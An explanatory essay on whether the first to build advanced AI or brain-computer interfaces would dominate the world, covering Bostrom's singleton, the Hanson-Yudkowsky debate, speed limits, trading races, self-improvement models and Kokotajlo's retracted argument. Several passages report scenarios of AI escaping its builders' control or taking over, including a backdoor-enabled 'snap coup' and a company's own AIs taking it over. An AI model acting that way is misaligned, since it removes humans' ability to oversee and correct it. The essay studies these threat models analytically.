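# Would the first to build advanced AI or brain-computer interfaces dominate everyone else?

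## What is the winner-take-all claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

The winner-take-all claim is that whoever first builds sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence or brain-computer interfaces will dominate everyone else, because no rival will be able to catch up, resist or deter them. Its parts come from a small literature published between the 1960s and 2014. Since then the claim has entered political debate, where some people cite it as a reason for the United States to build the technology before China does.

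Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts instead mean an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The two definitions are far apart, because an AI that is smarter than any single person would still face several billion people, with their institutions and their own computers. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. In the BCI version of the claim, these devices make their users so much more capable that they gain the same kind of head start.

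Leverage is the ability to make others comply because of what one can do to them or withhold from them. Deterrence keeps a party from acting by threatening harm it will not accept. It often protects the weaker side, as a small nuclear arsenal can. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. If the holder uses such an advantage fully, the result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

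### The five premises

As an argument, the claim has five premises.

1. Someone gets ahead of everyone else by a meaningful margin.
2. The lead grows, or at least lasts.
3. The leader can turn the lead into power over others.
4. Rivals cannot stop this in time.
5. The winner can keep the power.

The winner-take-all claim holds only if all of these conditions are met. If several actors arrive together, there is no single winner. If followers catch up within months by hiring the leader's staff or stealing its work, the lead is temporary. If the leader excels in mathematics or advertising but never gains the ability to coerce, other governments still control their own territory. If rivals see what is coming and can still wreck the project or retaliate, the leader is only one power among several. And if the leader conquers everyone but loses control ten years later, it has built a temporary empire,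 as many past conquerors did.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the case for racing China, similarly separates that case into premises. The first is that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. This premise is about what could exist, so someone could accept it and still doubt that either superpower will get such a technology much before the other.

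Some invented numbers show how a chain like this weakens. Suppose each premise has a probability of 0.7, given that the ones before it hold. Then

P(all five) = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

So a person can think each link is likely and still think the conclusion is unlikely. If each link has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59, and for the conclusion to have even odds, each link needs a probability of about 0.87. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

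Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also make the claim look less likely than it is. Splitting a story into more steps can shrink the estimate, and it is easy to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps hold. The premises are not independent. If one project has already pulled far ahead and kept going, it is more likely to be able to coerce its neighbours than it seems today, and a very fast takeoff would make several of the premises more likely at once. The product also covers only one route to a single world power. States could instead create one by treaty, without anyone winning a race.

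### Weaker claims that resemble it

A first-mover advantage in business is much more modest than domination. The first company to enter a market may earn high profits for years while its competitors go on trading. A market with only a few firms also falls far short of domination, since the firms constrain each other and governments can tax or regulate all of them. Amadori and colleagues quote an investor presentation from the AI company Anthropic, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Taken at face value, this means several companies would have a lasting lead, which doesn't imply that any of them could give orders to a government.

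Military superiority is harder to distinguish from domination, because it is a form of leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who thinks a decisive strategic advantage is plausible, concedes in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that although the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in the few nations with the most advanced technology, there were always several of them and they kept each other in check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". A coalition could hold such an advantage for decades while its rivals kept their governments, armies and nuclear weapons.

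Evidence for the modest claims therefore only partly supports the stronger ones. A firm's growing market share is relevant to whether leads last, but barely relevant to whether a leader could disarm anyone.

### Where the idea came from

The mechanism behind the winner-take-all claim comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His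 argument compares the machine with mankind, so by itself it implies nothing about which of several rival builders would benefit, or whether only one would.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that question in blog posts in late 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computer tools could help people make computer tools faster, but he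 lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Gaps widen when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they need each other's inputs. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The two disagreed about how strong each factor would be for AI, and neither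 had measurements.

Near the end, the dispute shifted from how fast AI improves to secrecy and sabotage, that is, whether rivals can act in time. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting that a single AI could grow from insignificance to world-conquering strength within about a week, and he found no good reason to expect it. Yudkowsky replied that his core argument did not require a week and would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson responded that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of.

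In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person a milder claim than winner-take-all, that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. If the first movers ended up with, say, a third of the world economy, this milder claim would be true but the winner-take-all claim would be false. Hanson recalled that Edinburgh had gained something from its early part in the Industrial Revolution without taking over the world. Yudkowsky said that people with BCIs might design the next generation of BCIs, though he expected the purest and fastest explosion to come from an AI rewriting its own code.

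The last step in the argument comes from Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, which defines a singleton as a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Bostrom thought one would more likely than not form eventually, and he named a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology as one way this could happen. He thought it might be permanently stable if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. He also saw forces working against a singleton, such as wider use of cryptography.

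In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between a leader and its nearest follower. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, he put that gap at between one month (sending a person into space) and 60 months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads). A takeoff of hours, days or weeks would normally be over before the second project began its own. If takeoff took many years or decades, several projects would be under way at the same time. In between, either could happen. In Bostrom's example, each project takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its nearest competitor. Each takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point after which the system does more to improve itself than everyone outside it does. The leader then reaches strong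 superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

Bostrom held that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and let it disable its competitors. But he chose the timings to make the point, and three months is long enough only if the leader can turn superior research into superior force in about that time.

Bostrom also asked whether the holder of such an advantage would use it. A lead turns into dominance only if the leader is able to dominate and chooses to. The United States may have had such an advantage, or had one within reach, from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb, but it did not form a singleton. Human organisations rarely risk everything for a chance of more, they observe moral limits, and they fear the unforeseen results of drastic acts. Bostrom warned that an AI might have none of these restraints.

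Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early reply in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about that chapter. He agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change. He also expected that others would seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force before the firm could begin seizing theirs. Much of the later disagreement is about whether change would be both fast and surprising.

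### Who believes it now, and who would win

Amadori and colleagues sort present-day opinion into three "doctrines". Adherents of the dominance doctrine broadly accept the winner-take-all claim set out above. The clearest example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), under the heading *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. Adherents of the extinction doctrine, including Yudkowsky, largely agree about the speed and the power, but they deny that the builders would remain in control, so no human would win the race. Adherents of the replacement doctrine, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, see AI as a very important but ordinary technology. They expect it to do much of the work that people do now, faster and more cheaply, while separate states and a recognisable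 economy survive.

The sorting is based on public statements, so it shows which positions exist but not how many people hold each. The people who made it work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that warn about superintelligence, and they end by calling for international coordination. They acknowledge that many people fit more than one position. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expect very rapid progress, yet both have written essays in which the political and economic order survives mostly intact. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, takes AI seriously and doubts only that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Wang argues that unless the advantage is decisive at once, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind American ones, much as the United States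 could not keep the atomic bomb to itself.

The dispute between the dominance and extinction camps shows that the five premises don't specify who the "someone" is. It might be a state, a company, a small group inside either, or the AI itself. If it is the AI, every premise could hold and its makers would still be among the losers. Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control whether and how it gets built. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they answered to the US military, which answered to a government and through it to an electorate of roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Grace observed in the same 2014 discussion that although the United States might have dominated the world with the bomb, any small group within the project would have found that hard. Amadori and colleagues fear that superintelligence would remove this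 safeguard. An engineer or intruder who planted a backdoor in such a system might be able to carry out what they call a "snap coup" against the state that had won the race.

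## Does being faster give an agent decisive leverage?

In arguments about a single winner, "fast" can mean three things. An agent may think faster, getting through more reasoning in an hour than its rivals. It may improve faster, so that its lead grows. Or it may act first and reach some prize before anyone else. Having one of these advantages doesn't guarantee the others. Thinking quickly is little help in a chess game without clocks, and a slow thinker can still act first by starting early. Improving faster depends on whether AI can speed up AI research, which is a separate question from what a fast agent can do to others at its current level of ability.

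### Thinking a thousand times faster

Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, such a system could do almost three years of thinking in a day. If a government took a weekend to answer its demands, the system could spend the equivalent of more than five years working through the possible answers.

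*Superintelligence 5*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises why he thought a machine could think very fast. Digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. But these figures are for components, and a machine that needs many more steps than a brain for each thought would lose much of the advantage. The outside world would also seem very slow to a fast mind. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope by being tiny or virtual, but neither would make a tank or a factory move faster.

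An AI's owners could also run many copies of it, since copying a trained system is far quicker than training another surgeon or engineer. But copies don't fully substitute for speed. In the reading group's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

In August 2026, OpenAI offered its model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the top speed is roughly 200 times the pace of ordinary speech. This is only a crude measure of thinking speed, because models often write out long chains of reasoning that a person would skip. The independent tester Artificial Analysis, in its *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence,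 Performance, and Price*, listed Mercury 2 at 939 tokens a second, but that model was not among the most intelligent. Customers can also buy speed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they can get tokens up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. A rival who can buy the same speed is not far behind, although OpenAI limited its preview to a chosen group.

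Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem give some idea of what many copies of an AI can do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete one, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. Two months later, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that 1,000 agents had done it again in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster. The 1,000 agents had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the earlier team had already proved, so their number doesn't explain all of the speed-up. Even with these advantages, the speed-up was probably smaller than the increase in the number of agents. A formal proof is also unusually easy to divide among agents, because a computer can check each piece separately.

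Extra copies of an AI researcher bring less than proportional gains, as Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but in research a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. The copies need different tasks, some tasks must wait for the results of others, and someone has to put the pieces together. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training.

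### The part that does not speed up

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share p of that time is thinking. If thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the thinking takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied it to computers with many processors. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same formula for work with AI agents, where the slow part is human judgement about whatever is new in a task.

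| Share of thinking, p | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The table is also relevant to competition between two fast rivals, because how far one can pull ahead depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and one competitor thinks 1,000 times faster than people while the other thinks 10 times faster. If half the project is thinking, the first finishes after about 50 days and the second after 55, so a hundredfold advantage in thinking speed saves only five days. If 99% is thinking, they need about 1.1 and 10.9 days, so the first could complete nearly ten such projects before the second completed one.

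Biomedicine offers a more realistic calculation. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months were spent waiting for biological processes, such as the growth of cells or tumours. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster cut the project to 12.2 months, a threefold gain. If robots also did the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project took 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and waiting made up 83% of that time.

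They also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, who thought these factors were too optimistic for the tasks that mattered most. All seven who judged the factor for designing experiments called it an overestimate, and seven of eight said the same of the factor for carrying them out. The sample is small, and experts can be wrong about how their own work will change.

A fast agent can partly get around the limit by planning and running a hundred other experiments while it waits for one, if it has enough laboratories. It then learns much more in a year, but it doesn't get the first result any sooner.

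### Which goals are mostly thinking?

Few people have measured p for the goals that matter in a struggle for power, but a rough ranking is possible. Writing software probably has the p closest to 1, though programs still have to run before anyone knows whether they work. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. The company expects faster models to allow several rounds in one working day.

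Cyber operations also have a high p, since finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it both happen inside computers. Most delays come from the target. For example, an intruder may have to wait for an employee to log in or an administrator to connect a backup. In persuasion, an AI can write the message almost instantly, but people read at their own pace, ask their friends and vote on a fixed date. Running many copies of the AI helps more than speed here, because the copies can hold a million conversations at once.

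For factories p is much lower. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process several times. Weapons tests are similar, since someone has to build the weapon, move it to a site, fire it and measure what happened. p is also low for most of what it takes to hold territory.

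The ranking assumes that a better thinker would do the same physical work as everyone else, only with shorter pauses between the steps. That is the weakest part of the calculation. A planner with years to prepare each test might choose better tests and need fewer of them. If good planning divides the physical work by k, the speed-up becomes

1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s).

If physical work takes half of a project's time (p = 0.5) and thought becomes 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), the whole project goes about twice as fast. Cutting the time for physical work to a fifth would raise that speed-up to almost 10, while making thought a million times faster would leave it at about 2. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, similarly treats AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the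 bottlenecks.

People disagree about how large k could be. The post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raised the bottleneck objection against a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. A commenter answered in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* that the slowest step may be slow only because people are bad at it. A person with a calculator is much better at arithmetic than a person alone, but a person adds nothing to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. This is a fair point about steps that consist of thinking, but it doesn't apply to waiting for a tumour to grow, unless a simulation can replace the tumour.

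Simulators are the most promising way to shrink the physical share. Trammell notes that an accurate one would let engineers test many changes to a production line in parallel. But a simulator needs real-world data. After 1992 the United States maintained its nuclear warheads without explosive tests by relying largely on computer models, which it could check against about a thousand earlier explosions. A newcomer with a new kind of weapon has no such record. Because the effect of replacing experiments with simulations is so hard to predict, Hebenstreit and colleagues left it out of their estimates.

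### Races that last microseconds

Financial markets offer a measured case of the first to act taking the whole prize. Trading firms post quotes, which are offers to buy or sell at a stated price. When news changes a share's value, existing quotes become stale. The firm that posted a stale quote tries to cancel it, while other firms try to trade against it first, which traders call sniping. The exchange processes messages in order of arrival, so one firm gets the trade and the rest get nothing. The winner doesn't need private information, because every firm in the race has seen the same news.

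Ordinary market records omit failed attempts, so they don't show who lost these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the full message traffic of the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015 for *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. It came to about 2.2 billion messages, including the replies telling firms they were too late. For the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, they counted 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume. The top three firms won about 55% of them, and the top six won 82%.

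The prizes in these races were tiny and the winners kept changing, so the races are an imperfect small-scale model of the winner-take-all claim. The average race was worth about £2, although Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The three most successful firms also accounted for about 66% of the losses, so the fastest firms were often beating one another. A firm that lost could try again a minute later. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma: every firm has to pay for speed so that others don't trade against its outdated quotes, and investors bear the cost. The London data are old, but *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats similar races as the leading explanation for orders that reach the American exchange CME within microseconds of each other. CME's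 public data can't confirm or rule this out because they omit failed attempts.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the arms race on the rules of the exchange and proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rival would benefit only if news arrived in the window of about 10 microseconds when it could still react before the auction and its rival could not. That window is one ten-thousandth of the interval. If the news came earlier, the slower firm could cancel its outdated quote in time. If several firms still wanted to trade against the same quote, they would compete on price, and the gain would go to the owner of the quote. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that ended these races would lower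 investors' trading costs, measured by the cost of liquidity, by 17%.

The firms and their computers would be just as fast under the new rule, but their speed would earn them almost nothing. Speed decides the outcome when rules or physics reward the first mover and the loser cannot respond. An intruder who copies a secret design has won for good, because nobody can take the knowledge back. If the intruder shuts down a power grid instead, engineers can restart it and the government can retaliate for months afterwards.

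### When the defender is fast too

A system that thinks 1,000 times faster than people will probably not face opponents who use only their own brains. Rivals and defenders will have fast AI too, so the system's advantage depends on how much faster it is than their AI. Against unaided people, it would have nearly three years of thought for each of their days. Against a defender whose AI runs 500 times faster than people, it would have two days of thought for each of the defender's, which is a useful but much smaller advantage.

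The defender may still lose if its AI has to wait for human approval. Suppose an attack takes ten minutes, the defender's AI finds the right response in one minute, and a manager needs 30 minutes to approve it. The response takes 31 minutes, and even an infinitely fast AI would only reduce that to 30. OpenAI's teams work this way during system failures. A fast model reads the logs and helps prepare a fix, while engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment. Larger institutions can be much slower. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one finding that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review.

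In the trading model that Aquilina and colleagues used, a slow firm always loses when its quote is caught in a race. Slow firms can still stay in business because the gap between their buying and selling prices covers these losses. A country that loses control of its power grid or its weapons has no comparable way to recover, so the comparison with markets may make slow defence look safer than it is.

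Defenders can make some decisions in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop employee who stops a thief at once because the company worked out the procedure months earlier. Defenders can also let a machine approve actions. When Martin and colleagues ran their 1,000 agents, an automatic classifier checked every command before it ran. But pre-approved rules work best against foreseen attacks, and an automatic approver can wrongly disconnect a hospital at machine speed. An attacker usually has less to lose from a mistake and can let its AI act without approval, so it could beat a defender whose AI is just as fast.

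## Can a lead of a few months in AI research become impossible to close?

AI companies already use AI for part of their own research. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, a project that starts slightly ahead might keep increasing its lead. This applies Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a race between projects. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the loop in which AI improves AI software as the classic version and distinguishes it from loops that also improve hardware. The software loop is the most likely to matter within months because it doesn't need new chip factories.

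### The loop and its strength

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. A better algorithm lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, which then look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

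With each doubling of efficiency the workforce doubles, while the work needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes four months, the later ones take this long:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 1 month | 5 days |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.5 months | 1.4 months |
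| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 13 months | 58 months |

If r is above 1, progress speeds up until the software nears its physical limits. If r is below 1, progress fades, although the company may still have gained a lot when AI took over from people. A one-off jump in speed can therefore happen whatever the value of r.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at past gains in software efficiency in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that r could well be above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of the resulting explosion. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI fully automates the research, with a median of 1.2. They guessed that the loop had a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The range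 for r includes both runaway growth and rapid fading, and the data come from a period when humans did the research.

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. They have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a thousand extra researchers with no extra chips would spend much of their time in a queue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiment computing matter equally. Research output is then proportional to

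√(labour × computing for experiments).

If 100 times as much labour gives only 10 times the output when computing is fixed, r falls by half. An r of 1.2 from a period when labour and computing grew together would drop to 0.6 when only labour grows, and the loop would fade.

A lab short of chips could still speed up its research, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments and a better researcher may need fewer of them. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. If an idea's benefit appears only in the largest models, testing it still means waiting for chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described computing power as a limit on progress that might become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI's experimenters were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in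 January 2025, but the company had also acquired far more chips, so its figures don't separate the effect of more chips from that of better software or researchers.

### The ratio can explode while the time lead stays fixed

A rival may still be able to catch up even if r is well above 1, depending on whether one measures the lead in time or in capability. The time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is than the follower at a given moment.

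Under ordinary exponential growth, the time between the two competitors and the ratio of their capabilities both stay constant. If capability doubles every six months and the follower is three months behind, the leader is always √2, or about 1.4, times as capable, however much both improve.

Now let growth feed on itself more strongly, so that

dA/dt = A²,

where A is capability. A competitor that starts at A₀ then has A = 1/(1/A₀ − t). Let the leader start at 1 and the follower at 0.9.

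| Time | Leader | Follower | Capability ratio | Time lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 | 0.11 |

At time 0.99 the leader's capability is 100, 12 times the follower's. The follower passes through the same stages at the same speed and reaches 100 at time 1.10. Its lag in time stays at 0.11 throughout.

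In the equation the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 1, which can't happen, so growth has to stop somewhere. If it stops at 100, and the time lead of 0.11 stands for three months, the leader is at least twice as capable as its rival for about five and a half months, but at least ten times as capable for only 19 days. If growth stops at 10,000 instead, the ratio between their capabilities peaks at about 1,100, and the tenfold advantage lasts a little over three months. Raising the ceiling above that increases the peak ratio but hardly prolongs the tenfold advantage. The leader wins only if it does something decisive during that period or slows the rival down.

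The square law is also an extreme case. In the model behind the table of doublings, the growth law is dA/dt ∝ A^(2 − 1/r), so A² means r is infinite and ideas never get harder to find. With r at 1.2, the exponent is only about 1.17. The same 10% head start makes the leader 1.17 times as capable as the follower when the leader reaches 10, and 1.25 times as capable when it reaches 100. The leader would have to improve about 110,000-fold before it was twice as capable. So moderate self-improvement does little to widen a small lead, even if it makes everyone's progress very fast.

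These calculations assume that both competitors follow the same growth law, and they may not. If the follower has fewer chips and grows half as fast at any given capability (dA/dt = A²/2), it reaches 100 at time 2.2, and the time lead grows from 0.22 to 1.2. Unequal resources can therefore lengthen a lead in a way that self-improvement alone does not. Theft shortens the lead, because a follower that steals the leader's model jumps to the leader's level at once.

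### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The difference between the two measures caused a problem for one of the best-known arguments for a decisive lead. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts argued against a view that its supporters often trace to Christiano. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and no single project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop continuously and across many projects, which copy, trade with and steal from one another. If one got ahead, the others would form coalitions against it. Christiano's slogan was that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

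Kokotajlo accepted the slogan but argued that a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that a fighter plane could beat planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He was fairly confident, though he said he was no historian, that several times in the past 300 years one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

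To keep such a lead, the project would keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone's published ones, so it would not have to out-innovate the rest of the world. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, since they depend on people and institutions that would not have become 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its bomb four years after the United States did. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to take over if it chose to.

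He withdrew the central step of his argument by early 2021, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and the whole field produces 100 a year, the project is a year ahead. Once the field produces 1,000 a year, the same 100 secrets put the project only about five weeks ahead, and it needs 1,000 to be a year ahead again.

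Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead. He then supposed that the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. This is like a strong wind that blows equally on both cars and supplies 90% of the acceleration. The distance grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. Many people had attacked this step in the comments, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed the mistake.

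He now concluded nearly the opposite, that the more widely the research is shared, the harder it becomes for anyone to keep a lead in time. This is a strong point for Christiano's side, and it doesn't depend on anyone forming a coalition or spying.

But Kokotajlo kept much of his original position. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in such a takeoff, and that leads of that size are reasonably common. He thought a corporation that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also still guessed that such an advantage was more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because the spread of ideas through society would not speed up as much as their production.

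One commenter asked whether the power to defeat others might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". A follower three months behind an opponent 12 times as capable may be defeated before it can catch up. But if a modest ratio is not enough to defeat anyone, the follower catches up.

The review also narrowed Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano, who had told him that a major power could well pull ahead technologically and then easily win a war, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods if progress accelerated. Christiano's doubts were about companies. Kokotajlo replied that he was picturing a company that took over the government from inside, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than one at war with the United States. He thought this would quite possibly happen after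 the company's own AIs had taken it over.

The share of AI research that is still public therefore matters, and it has probably fallen since 2019, which helps developers who keep their findings secret. When outside evaluators wrote about Anthropic's research in late 2026, the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

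### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. The story measures how much this AI speeds up the company's research with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including time spent waiting for experiments. In the story the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, rises to 3 with a model called Agent-2, and reaches 10 in 2027, before a superhuman AI researcher is developed.

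The multiplier speeds up research but does not change the limits of what software can achieve. If ordinary research would reach those limits in five to ten years, research 100 times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days. The follower would later reach the same limits and catch up, unless the leader had acted to stop it first.

The AI 2027 scenario includes both complications that the equations leave out. China's leading project is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models and has much less computing power, so it should lose ground. Then Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and China gets the research multiplier along with them. AI 2027 estimates that stealing even the earlier Agent-1 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%.

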